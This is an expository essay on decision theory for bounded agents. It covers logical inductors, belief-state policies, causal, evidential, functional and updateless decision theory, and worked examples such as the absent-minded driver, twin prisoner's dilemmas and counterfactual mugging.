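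A trader can profit even from sentences that arithmetic does not prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what has been proved so far. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, its profits have no limit.

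We value a trader's holdings on a given day in every world that fits the theorems proved so far and in which words such as "and" and "not" have their usual logical meanings. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all these worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of price lists that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

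This criterion relaxes a traditional requirement that nobody should be able to offer an agent a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. A bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the agent doesn't can construct such a set, so only an omniscient agent could meet that requirement. Logical inductors need only withstand traders with limited computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every theorem-proving process of this kind. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader would gain nothing by trading. To ensure that such prices exist, they require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" by buying shares in it below 50 cents and selling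 them at 50 cents or more, which would be profitable whatever the price was. But if the trader's orders are continuous, it must neither buy nor sell at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells.

If the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually gives each of the ten possible values of a distant digit a credence of about 10%. It also learns how sentences are related. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The inductor eventually learns to give the three possible outputs for a new input credences that add up to nearly 1, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. In the limit of infinite time, all its credences become coherent.

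The guarantees apply only in the long run, not on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if we changed every price to 0 on the 23rd day, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. An agent that has to act on day 23 therefore can't rely on the criterion to give it sensible beliefs. The inductor also doesn't choose which sentences to work on, so its prices may be uninformative about the sentences the agent's decision depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

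Logical inductors are more useful for showing that an agent can condition on its own belief list. The language includes sentences about the inductor's own prices, and the inductor learns accurate beliefs about them. A sentence such as "my credence that the digit is even is above 0.6" therefore has a price, and the agent can estimate how well a bet would turn out if that sentence were true. Conditioning on the entire list requires sentences that describe all of it, as in Eisenstat's modified version.

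### The complete internal state

A computer's next action depends on its program, its memory, its clock and any new data it receives. Once the new data are in memory, the complete internal state is always enough to determine that action. This state includes the algorithm, which a transcript leaves out.

Conditioning a policy on the agent's complete internal state is very hard. The agent would need to estimate how well an action would turn out given the setting of every bit in its memory. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible settings, so the agent couldn't store a separate credence for each in the same memory. Most differences between settings are also irrelevant to the choice. A chess program might store the same estimates in different parts of its memory on two occasions, and a policy over complete internal states would need a separate entry for each arrangement.

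Some parts of the internal state do matter. A chess player who slightly prefers the knight move should probably think further with ten minutes left on the clock, but not with ten seconds left. We can add "I have ten seconds left" to the belief list without including the rest of the internal state.

### Programs with tests about beliefs

Many different belief lists call for the same action, so a policy usually doesn't need a separate entry for each. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced *knowledge-based programs*, which contain instructions such as "if you know that φ, do this; otherwise do that". A computer can't run these programs directly, because "know" refers to implicit knowledge, which the computer may be unable to work out. Halpern and colleagues therefore propose *algorithmic programs*, in which the tests refer to algorithmic knowledge.

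They illustrate the difference with a computer that keeps sending a message until it knows that the recipient has it. A message from a third computer might logically imply that the recipient already has the first message. Engineers would normally ignore this and have the sender continue until it receives an acknowledgement, so they mean "know" in the algorithmic sense.

Lang and Zanuttini's *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs* extends the tests to probabilities. In one of its examples, two of five doors hide tigers and another hides a princess. Listening at a door with a tiger behind it produces a growl half the time, and listening at any other door produces silence. The program has the agent listen once at each of the first four doors, then keep listening at whichever door is least likely to hide a tiger until the probability of a tiger there is 0.1 or less, and then open that door.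 In one run, the agent hears a growl only at the third door, so the probability of a tiger behind the first door is about 0.2. Two more silences at the first door reduce this to 0.11 and then to 0.06, and the agent opens it. The agent would also have opened it at a probability of 0.03, so the program does not need to distinguish the two cases.

Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, such a program can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent policy that lets the agent look up its next action quickly. But the agent may have to do a lot of computation to evaluate the program's tests. Lang and Zanuttini have in mind slow-moving systems, such as the Mars rover Curiosity, which have time for this. For an agent with little time to reason, even checking whether the probability of a tiger is at most 0.1 could be too hard. The test then has to refer to the credence currently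 on the agent's list, even if the evidence supports a different probability.

*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs with this kind of subjective test. In one example, a robot searches for coffee along a line and stops when it is certain it has arrived. Its sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at the right place and gives a false signal with probability 0.1 one unit away, but the robot believes the sensor is always accurate. A single false signal can therefore make it certain, and it stops in the wrong place. The program chose the right action for the robot's mistaken beliefs. The paper also shows that no algorithm can check in general whether programs like this one have the properties their designers want.

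A merged summary takes the grouping as far as possible, leaving one value for each action. The agent can use it to make the current choice but not to update its beliefs. In the bet with a cost of 1.65 per step, the agent should calculate if its credence that the problem is easy is either 0.5 or 0.6, so a merged summary treats the two states as one. If the next step fails, a credence of 0.5 falls to 0.42 and a credence of 0.6 falls to 0.525. The agent should now stop in the first case and continue in the second, but it can't tell from the summary which case it is in. It therefore has to keep the longer list in memory even if its policy only uses the summary.

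Using merged summaries to find a policy is also circular. To decide which states to merge, we have to know which action to take in each one, which is what the policy is supposed to specify. Merging is mainly useful to someone who already has a good policy, or an expert's rule of thumb, and wants to write it down briefly.

### One belief state at two junctions

The agent in the previous example has to keep a record of past failures. An agent that forgets may return to an earlier belief state, and its policy must then give the same response again. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied this problem with the example of an absent-minded driver.

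The driver is going home along a motorway with two junctions. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and at the second the driver can't remember passing the first. The driver therefore has the same belief state at both, and a belief policy has a single entry for them.

If the entry is "leave", the driver always leaves at the first junction and gets 0. If it is "continue", the driver gets 1. The driver can do better by choosing at random. If the driver continues with probability c each time, the probability of leaving at the second junction is c(1 − c), and the probability of passing both is c². The expected value is

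4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

This is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver who could remember passing the first junction would get 4.

In the alarm example, the agent could choose the best action for each observation separately, because each entry in its policy applied to at most one choice. The driver's single entry can apply twice in the same journey, which is why the expression contains c². Suppose the driver has adopted c = 2/3 and reaches a junction. The driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so a natural credence for being at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. This credence depends on the driver's beliefs about their own policy. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, given how the driver will act at the second, and 1 at the second, so it is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since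 the two actions are worth the same, action selection does not determine how often the driver should continue. To find c = 2/3, the driver needs to compare whole policies.

An agent whose belief list covers only the digit is in a similar position in the bet with costly calculation. Its credence returns to 0.5 after every failed step, so one entry in its policy determines what it does each time. It can also gain by choosing at random, since calculating with probability 0.25 each time is worth about 0.016. That beats always declining, but it is much less than the 0.10 the agent could gain by also tracking how hard the problem seems.

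In Lang and Zanuttini's language, the program "continue; leave" solves the driver's problem. It can give different instructions for the same belief state because the agent keeps its place in the program. But that place is part of the agent's internal state, and the driver forgets it too. A brain scan might well show some difference between the driver at the first junction and at the second, but a policy can't use that difference unless the driver has access to it.

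Having one policy entry for two moments can also help an agent. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. The experimenter tells the agent when it is on the second try, so the two tries have different inputs and separate policy entries. If the agent chooses each entry separately and is more than two-thirds confident that it will choose red on the other try, red has the higher expected value, and the agent can end up with $5. If it couldn't tell the two tries apart, a single entry would cover both, and it would choose green and get $10.

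## Restating what a decision procedure is

We can now compare the new definition of a policy with the old one. Let U be utility, and let E_s be the expected value calculated with the credences in belief state s.

| | A policy π is a function from | The best policy has the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | observations (or histories) to actions | E_s[U, if the agent follows π] |
| New definition | belief states to actions | E_s[U, if the agent follows π] |

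The old and new definitions differ only in which functions the evaluator can choose from. In the parity bet, the offer was the only observation and there were three possible actions, so the old definition allows three policies. The agent could end up in any of three belief states, so the new definition allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One of these is "bet on the result if there is one, else decline", which was worth 6.

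### Input, scoring state and inference

For the omniscient agent, a single prior served three purposes. It was the *scoring state*, whose credences the evaluator used to compare policies. Conditionalized on the history, it gave the belief state in which the agent acted. It also determined how the agent would move from one belief state to the next, because the agent changed its credences only by conditionalizing. A bounded agent needs separate specifications of the scoring state, the belief state that the policy takes as input, and the inference that produces new beliefs, such as a search for proofs or ten minutes of thought about a chess position.

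The belief state a policy takes as input can differ from the one used to score the policy, and the two are easy to confuse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that if we judge choices by the person's prior, they should eat avocado, which is absurd. In a comment on the essay, Demski replies that the choice is a function of what the person knows when they make it, and that the prior is used only to score such functions. Suppose the prior credence in preferring avocado was 0.6, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Under the prior, "always avocado" is worth 0.6, "always hummus" is worth 0.4, and "whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1. The third policy is best, and it has the person eat hummus because they now know they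 prefer it.

Inference matters because the same policy can be worth different amounts to agents who reason differently. Betting on the result was worth 6 to an agent with a 60% chance of finishing its calculation. It would be worth 9 to an agent with a 90% chance, and nothing to one that never calculates. For a single choice that nobody else predicts, the score of a policy is

Σ_b P_s(the agent reaches b) × E_s[U | b, π(b)].

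The inference determines the first factor, and the policy determines which action appears in the second.

We keep the inference separate from the decision procedure so that the evaluator can be uncertain about the inference's results and still plan a response to each. If we included the inference, we would return to the old definition, because a deterministic inference and a policy together make a function from histories to actions. The separation does exclude most of a chess player's skill, which lies in working out what to believe about each move.

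The scoring state belongs to whoever selects the policy, who might be an engineer or the agent itself at an earlier time. Two evaluators can rank the same 27 policies for the parity bet differently. The decision procedure in the new sense is therefore only the function from belief states to actions, but evaluating it also requires the other two parts.

### Causal and evidential decision theory as belief policies

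"Take the action with the highest expected utility by your current beliefs" takes a belief state and returns an action, so it is a belief policy, provided it includes a way to break ties. In the alarm example, it meant repairing the machine whenever the probability of a fault was above 0.3. "Repair above 0.5" and "never repair" are also belief policies.

Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate an action's expected utility, so the rule has several versions. In *evidential decision theory*, the agent weights each outcome by its credence in that outcome given that it takes the action. In *causal decision theory*, it weights each outcome by its credence that the action would cause it. Only evidential decision theory counts correlations between an action and outcomes that the action doesn't cause.

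The two differ in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and an exact copy of it sit in separate rooms with the same information, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff.

An evidential agent reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. A causal agent reasons that its choice has no effect in the other room. If p is its credence that the copy will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is higher for every p. The causal agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

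An evaluator choosing among belief policies can treat the two theories as two of the candidates. With two actions and n belief states, there are 2ⁿ candidates, most of which correspond to no theory. One candidate follows causal decision theory except in belief states where the agent is sure it faces a copy. If following causal decision theory everywhere scores highest, the evaluator can choose that policy. So, judged by the evaluator's scoring state, the best belief policy is at least as good as either theory, ignoring the effort of finding it.

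Which candidate wins depends on the scoring state. MacAskill makes a similar point about which decision theory he would want his child to follow. His answer changes with what he believes about her genes and any predictors she might meet, and he would want her to follow a different theory if the world burned followers of the first at the stake. He adds that he doesn't apply any of these theories himself, because the calculations would take years. He mostly follows rough rules, which are also belief policies.

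### The traditional reply

A decision theorist who follows Savage or Richard Jeffrey could reply that none of this is new. Both judged actions by the agent's own probabilities. Their formulas contain no term for observations, so it makes no difference whether the agent's credences changed because it read a newspaper or because it finished a truth table. On this view, action selection always took belief states as its input. The new definition affects only theories in which the agent selects a policy in advance, because those theories defined policies over observations.

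The reply is correct about the form of the traditional theories. It explains why causal and evidential decision theory could become belief policies without rewriting, and why they did not need a separate scoring state, since an agent judges its actions by the same beliefs it acts on. But their formulas require coherent credences, so the traditional theories do not specify an action for incoherent belief states.

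Researchers also disagree about what a decision theory is for. MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging acts, from a *decision procedure*, the method someone follows when choosing. In chess the standard is checkmate, but a player who wants to win needs rules such as "don't bring the queen out too early". He takes causal and evidential decision theory to be criteria of rightness and thinks that theories about the best policy to follow answer a different question. He would rather use causal decision theory to judge each thing separately, such as an act or a kind of person, so that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates.

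*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on policy selection appeared, and the essay treats that work as a theory of commitment, or of cooperating with one's past self. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest to a disagreement about what the project of decision theory is. But philosophers have also debated whether a good procedure can justify the acts it leads to. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it requires acting against one's preferences.

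The new definition does not settle this dispute. A causal decision theorist could use it to choose a policy for a machine and still hold that the machine sometimes performs the wrong act.

### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* in 2017. It treats the agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function with two arguments, a decision problem P and an observation x. The agent considers each action a, supposes that the function returns a for these arguments, and asks how well things would go:

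FDT(P, x) = the action a with the highest expected utility, supposing that FDT(P, x) = a.

The supposition applies wherever anything evaluates the function for those arguments. In the twin prisoner's dilemma this happens in both rooms, so the agent compares both twins cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. It would do the same if a predictor had run the function last year to forecast its choice. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares says that an agent does better if it accounts for logical dependences of this kind as well as causal ones. He also says that people know how to do this in many simple cases, but not yet in general.

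The formula keeps the same form if its second argument is a belief state b. The function then takes b as its input, while the probabilities used to score its outputs can come from P. Demski's comment describes this arrangement in *updateless decision theory*, a related theory in which the agent judges its policy by its prior. But the supposition that FDT(P, b) = a becomes harder to specify. A bounded agent's b includes what it has worked out about arithmetic, its own program and perhaps FDT itself, and some of this may conflict with the supposition.

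A participant in the online discussion *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* reports having written a version of FDT that a computer could run, using provability logic, a logic of statements about what can be proved. This version handles observations and ordinary probabilities, but not other agents or probabilities for logical statements, so it can't take a bounded agent's belief state as its second argument.

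Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why this supposition is a problem even for observations. If the function returns "defect", "the function returns 'cooperate'" is a mathematical falsehood and so implies anything, as in the five-and-ten problem. Schwarz knows of no good model of supposition that avoids this. He also asks whether the agent should hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed when it supposes a different output for one problem. If it doesn't, it may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in some other problem.

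MacAskill objects mainly to what functional decision theory recommends. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes, the left-hand one for free or the right-hand one for $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left-hand box if the simulation chose the right-hand box. The predictor left a reliable note explaining that there is a bomb in the left-hand box. A follower of the theory takes that box anyway and burns to death, because an agent whose function returns "left" would almost never face a bomb. MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should take the act with the better result.

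Demski answers that we should judge the choice by the probabilities the problem gives before the agent reads the note. By those probabilities, a policy of choosing right costs $100 every time, and a policy of choosing left kills the agent once in 10²⁴ cases. Left is then better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. The two disagree about whether the agent's beliefs after it reads the note should also be the scoring state, a question discussed in the next section.

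### Twins who have proved different things

The question about other outputs matters in practice once the input is a belief state. Suppose the agent and its twin run the same policy, but one has proved an extra lemma while waiting. Their belief states differ, so the policy specifies an action for each. The agent is equally likely to be either twin.

| Action without the lemma | Action with the lemma | Payoff without | Payoff with | Average |
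|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator who chooses both entries together, before knowing which twin the agent will be, selects cooperation in both.

When the twins had the same belief state, the policy had to give them the same action. With two entries, it can give them different actions. Suppose the agent knows whether it has proved the lemma, cares about its own payoff, and chooses its own entry while holding the other fixed. Defecting gives it 5 instead of 3 if the other entry is "cooperate", and 1 instead of 0 if the other entry is "defect", so it defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1. This can happen even if the lemma has nothing to do with the game.

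Choosing one entry at a time is harmful here only because the agent scores each entry by the payoff of the twin it knows itself to be. If it scored each entry by the average payoff for both twins, cooperating would be better whatever the other entry was. It would average 3 rather than 2.5 if the other entry was to cooperate, and 2.5 rather than 1 if it was to defect. So the answer to Schwarz's question about other outputs depends on the choice of scoring state.

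An evidential agent may cooperate even without a guarantee that its twin will do the same. Let q be its credence that its twin's action will match its own, and suppose q is the same whichever action it takes. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. The agent should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At q = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that reason this way. Such an agent has credences about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's behaviour and everything else, including other agents. When it considers an action, it conditions on taking that action, which raises its credence in universes where agents like it do the same. The agents might be similar because they share an origin, as two AI systems built from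 the same base model do, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. An extra lemma would usually leave most of this similarity in place.

We could also restore the guarantee by having the policy ignore the lemma, so that both twins have the same input. This would help for the same reason that a single entry for both tries helped the agent with the red and green buttons. But whoever merges the two belief states must already know that the lemma is irrelevant to the choice.

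### When two procedures count as the same

So far we have assumed that the twins run the same policy. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same one. He imagines a foreign calculator that behaves like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, under different interpretations. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and then supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

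The difficulty also affects *Newcomb's problem*, one of the cases that functional decision theory is supposed to get right. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, the agent should leave the $1,000. But MacAskill points out that the predictor could go by nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both. The predictor would then not be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so a functional decision theorist would apparently have to take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be of this kind.

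A pragmatic version of functional decision theory from 2026 drops the question of whether two algorithms are really the same. The agent starts with the action causal decision theory gives. It then looks for a relabelling of inputs and outputs that makes some process in the world match its own decision process, and estimates how likely the match is to be real. The agent acts on the match if doing so has higher expected utility than the causal action. The two calculators match once we relabel the minus sign, whatever the sign means. The theory excludes the US economy because nobody has found a match that an agent could use. In the nationality case, the agent takes both boxes because its decision doesn't select its nationality.

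The relabelling need not cover every input, so it can match the belief state that includes the lemma with the one that lacks it. Let r be the agent's credence that this match is real, and suppose the agent expects its twin to defect if it isn't. Cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates if r is above 1/3. Finding the match takes reasoning, so this choice too can depend on more than the agent's observations.

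Critics of functional decision theory object that its defenders still have no measure of how closely two algorithms are linked beyond the correlation between their outputs. If correlation were enough, the theory would become a form of evidential decision theory, and an agent would leave the $1,000 even when the predictor had only checked for a gene that makes people take both boxes. The pragmatic version excludes the gene by accepting only matches that the agent could build or test, but tests on some inputs don't prove that two processes agree on the rest. An agent using this version would also do badly against a predictor that rewarded it for choosing its second-best option.

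Another approach is to write the decision problem as a program that takes a policy as its argument and returns a utility. The program calls the policy wherever the agent acts and wherever a copy or predictor runs the policy. In the original twin problem, it calls the policy twice with the same input. In the version with the lemma, it calls policy(b) and policy(b′), where b′ is the belief state that includes the lemma. The evaluator runs the program on every candidate policy and picks the one with the highest utility, or the highest average utility if the program involves chance. The evaluator never has to suppose that a function returns something it doesn't, because each candidate is a different function.

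This is the clearest statement of what it means to choose a whole policy, but the programmer must already have a view on whether the twin runs the same procedure in order to decide whether the twin's move is a call to "policy" or to something else. The commenter who used provability logic makes the same point about that version, saying that most of the problem is already solved once we have agreed to translate decision problems into its formulas. A bounded agent may also be unable to run the program, especially if the program contains other agents that are trying to simulate that agent.

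### Predicting one's own policy

A full belief state includes beliefs about what the agent will do next. The policy takes these predictions as part of its input, and whether they are accurate depends on the policy.

Suppose an agent must enter room A or room B, and a reliable predictor has already put a prize of 10 in the room it expects the agent to avoid. Let p be the agent's credence that it will enter A, and also its credence that the predictor expected it to. Under causal decision theory, entering A is worth 10(1 − p) and entering B is worth 10p. If p is 0.8, the agent should enter B. But if it notices this and lowers p to 0.2, it should enter A. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls this kind of effect *decision dependence*. She shows that it arises from causal decision theory's formula together with Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating on evidence that changes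 the credence in a proposition without making the proposition certain.

A belief state b predicts the policy accurately if its credence in each action equals the probability with which the policy takes that action in b. Let p be the agent's credence that it will enter A rather than B. The policy "enter B if p is at least 0.5, otherwise enter A" has no accurate state. The policy "enter A if p is at least 0.5, otherwise enter B" has two, at p = 1 and p = 0, and doesn't determine which one the agent will be in. If the policy can randomize, and the probability of entering A changes continuously with p, at least one accurate state must exist. For example, the policy "enter A with probability 1 − p" has one at p = 0.5.

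At p = 0.5, both rooms are worth 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer tossing a fair coin to any other way of choosing. *Comments on McClennen*, a philosophical paper on strategies of this kind, calls them weakly *self-ratifying*, meaning that someone who follows one has no reason either to change it or to keep to it. According to the paper, the trouble arises when an agent's strategy is evidence about something its actions can't affect, such as where the predictor has put the prize.

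The formula for scoring a policy assumed that the chance of reaching a belief state didn't depend on the policy. This can fail if belief states contain accurate predictions of the policy, since changing the policy then changes the predictions. In that case, the evaluator has to find the belief states consistent with the policy, and say which will occur if there are several.

Meulemans and colleagues face the same circularity with agents that learn to predict both their observations and their own actions. Their agent's prior affects how it plans, and its plans are part of the universe it is trying to predict, so changing the prior also changes what the agent should predict. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies the other might follow. One agent's best response to its list may not be on the other agent's list. If we add it, the other agent's best response can change, and the new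 response may be missing from the first agent's list. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best responses of agents who use those same lists.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a collection of hypotheses exists. They construct, for example, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They also prove that if an agent gives the true universe, itself included, a positive prior probability, its predictions almost surely converge to the correct ones, including its predictions of its own actions.

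The agent can still choose freely, because prediction and choice use separate parts of its beliefs. In the simplest version, it ignores its forecast of its own actions and compares all policies using only its beliefs about what would follow each action. The agent must give every possible history a positive probability so that it never divides 0 by 0 when it considers an action it doesn't expect to take.

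The agents in this theory choose actions by evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalize in their setting. Their policies take histories as input and their agents have unlimited computation, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose beliefs change while its history stays the same. The guarantee for logical inductors covers that case, but both guarantees concern the long run, so neither establishes what a pair of twins who play only once should expect of each other.

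## Choosing the beliefs from which policies are scored

A bounded agent's credences change as it thinks, so it has to choose which point in its reasoning to take credences from when it scores its own policies. Early credences may reflect too little mathematics to give sensible scores, but later ones may already include the answers the policy was meant to respond to.

The choice of beliefs doesn't change what the agent does in the parity bet, because it plans to bet on the result of its calculation and still prefers to once it has the result. The choice can matter when someone predicts the whole policy, as in MacAskill's bomb example, where the agent prefers the left-hand box given its beliefs before reading the note, but the right-hand box given its beliefs afterwards.

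### Counterfactual mugging with a coin and with a digit

The standard example of this conflict is *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. After tails, it asks the agent for 100. After heads, it gives the agent 10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows these rules in advance.

A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 by the agent's credences before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. If the agent scores the policies again after seeing tails, paying is worth −100. An agent that updates its credences and then chooses the best action therefore refuses. An *updateless* agent pays, because it keeps scoring policies with its original credences. It still learns that the coin landed tails, and it needs to know this to look up which action its policy prescribes.

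The predictor can also use a distant digit of π. It asks for 100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it gives the agent 10,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid on finding the digit odd. Let p be the scoring state's credence that the digit is odd. The policy of paying is then worth

10,000(1 − p) − 100p = 10,000 − 10,100p.

| Credence that the digit is odd | Value of the policy of paying |
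|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,950 |
| 0.9 | 910 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | −89.90 |
| 1 | −100 |

The value falls to zero when p is about 0.9901. Paying can therefore still score better than refusing when the scoring state includes a lot of evidence that the digit is odd, but not when it includes the digit itself.

### Whether to pay

Suppose the agent hears about the bet before it has calculated the digit, and someone offers to hold it to a promise to pay. The promise is worth 4,950, so the agent accepts. If nobody makes this offer, an agent that scores policies from its late state will refuse to pay. It can foresee this, so while it still doesn't know the digit, it has a reason to change how it decides. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one.

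Scott Garrabrant argues in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that the problem is common. In his version, the agent knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and it can take either 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided a predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0. But an agent that scores its options after learning the bit always takes the 10, because with a 0 the reward is already out of reach, and with a 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. Garrabrant says that poker is all about this kind of choice, and people also face it with secrets. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even if this hurts them socially, so that their refusal gives nothing away when they do have one.

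The case for refusing is that the agent gets nothing for its money. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, it knows that the digit could not have been even, so paying means giving up 100 for the sake of an impossible situation. Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, makes the loss more vivid with a repeated version. The predictor comes back every week and asks for another 100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought 10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent that pays the first time will keep paying every week. After two years it has lost 10,400. Demski expects many people to feel by then that they are wasting money on a world that doesn't exist, especially if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

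One commenter on the essay replied that this resembles a single mugging with recurring payments. That seems right, since repetition multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it can't turn a good policy into a bad one. Another commenter would pay if the mugging depended on a coin flip but not if it depended on a digit of π, because a world in which π had a different digit would be inconsistent with other things they have observed.

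A more practical problem with early scoring states is that they can be badly wrong. In the parity bet, not knowing the digit does no harm because the agent plans to use the result of its calculation, but a mistake about how far to trust that result does more damage. Suppose the early state gives a finished calculation only a 40% chance of being right. Since the agent has a 60% chance of finishing, "bet against the result" scores 0.6 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 1.2, which is better than declining. If finished calculations are in fact always right, the agent loses 10 every time it finishes one. Cole Wyeth raises this objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), warning that an early mistake in mathematics could leave an updateless agent stuck with a foolish strategy.

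Strange hypotheses can cause similar trouble. Demski imagines an agent that initially assigns a 50% probability to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is more than 4,950, refusing scores higher under the agent's initial credences, so the agent refuses on Earth too, even when it is certain that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent needs a wide range of initial hypotheses to learn, and some of them will probably be like this one. A commenter objected that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel out such hypotheses. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels.

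### Using an early state to select a program

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski scores policies with early beliefs and gives them late beliefs as input. Both come from the same logical inductor, the algorithm that sets prices for mathematical sentences. Let P_n be its prices after n steps, and let f(n) be a much smaller number of steps. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps.
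2. It lists some programs, each of which takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an action.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate how much utility it will get if it selects each program.
4. It selects the program with the highest estimate.
5. It runs the inductor for the full n steps, gives P_n to the selected program, and takes the action the program returns.

The selected program is a belief policy, and the early prices are its scoring state. The program can be short because the inductor does most of the computation. One candidate picks the action with the highest expected utility under P_n, which is ordinary action selection. Another, for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability P_n assigns to the other player cooperating. If both players use this program, they could push each other towards full cooperation, although each could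 gain by cooperating slightly less often.

The agent also experiments occasionally, at moments its early prices can't predict. This gives it evidence about programs it would otherwise never select. Experimenting solves the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that sometimes takes the $10 can't go on believing that the $10 is worthless.

The list of programs has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. But with a long list, the program with the highest estimate is often one the agent has overrated. If this happened regularly, a trader in the inductor's market could profit by betting against the top programs, and those bets would correct the prices. The trader needs time to find these programs, so the list can't grow too quickly. Demski thinks a suitable rate exists but doesn't calculate it.

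In the mugging with a digit of π, suppose the digit is too hard to predict in f(n) steps. The early prices then assign about equal probability to odd and even, so the program "pay if the digit is odd according to P_n" scores about 4,950. The agent selects this program and later pays, even though it has found out that the digit is odd. As with other results about logical inductors, this holds only in the long run.

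### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem called *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs a logical inductor for 1,000 steps and the agent runs one for 1,000,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will leave the other box, which contains $1,000.

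By step 1,000,000, the agent can calculate exactly what the predictor did. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so an agent that scores its actions from its beliefs at this late step takes both. The predictor can't repeat the agent's whole calculation, but over a long series of similar problems it learns that such agents take both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

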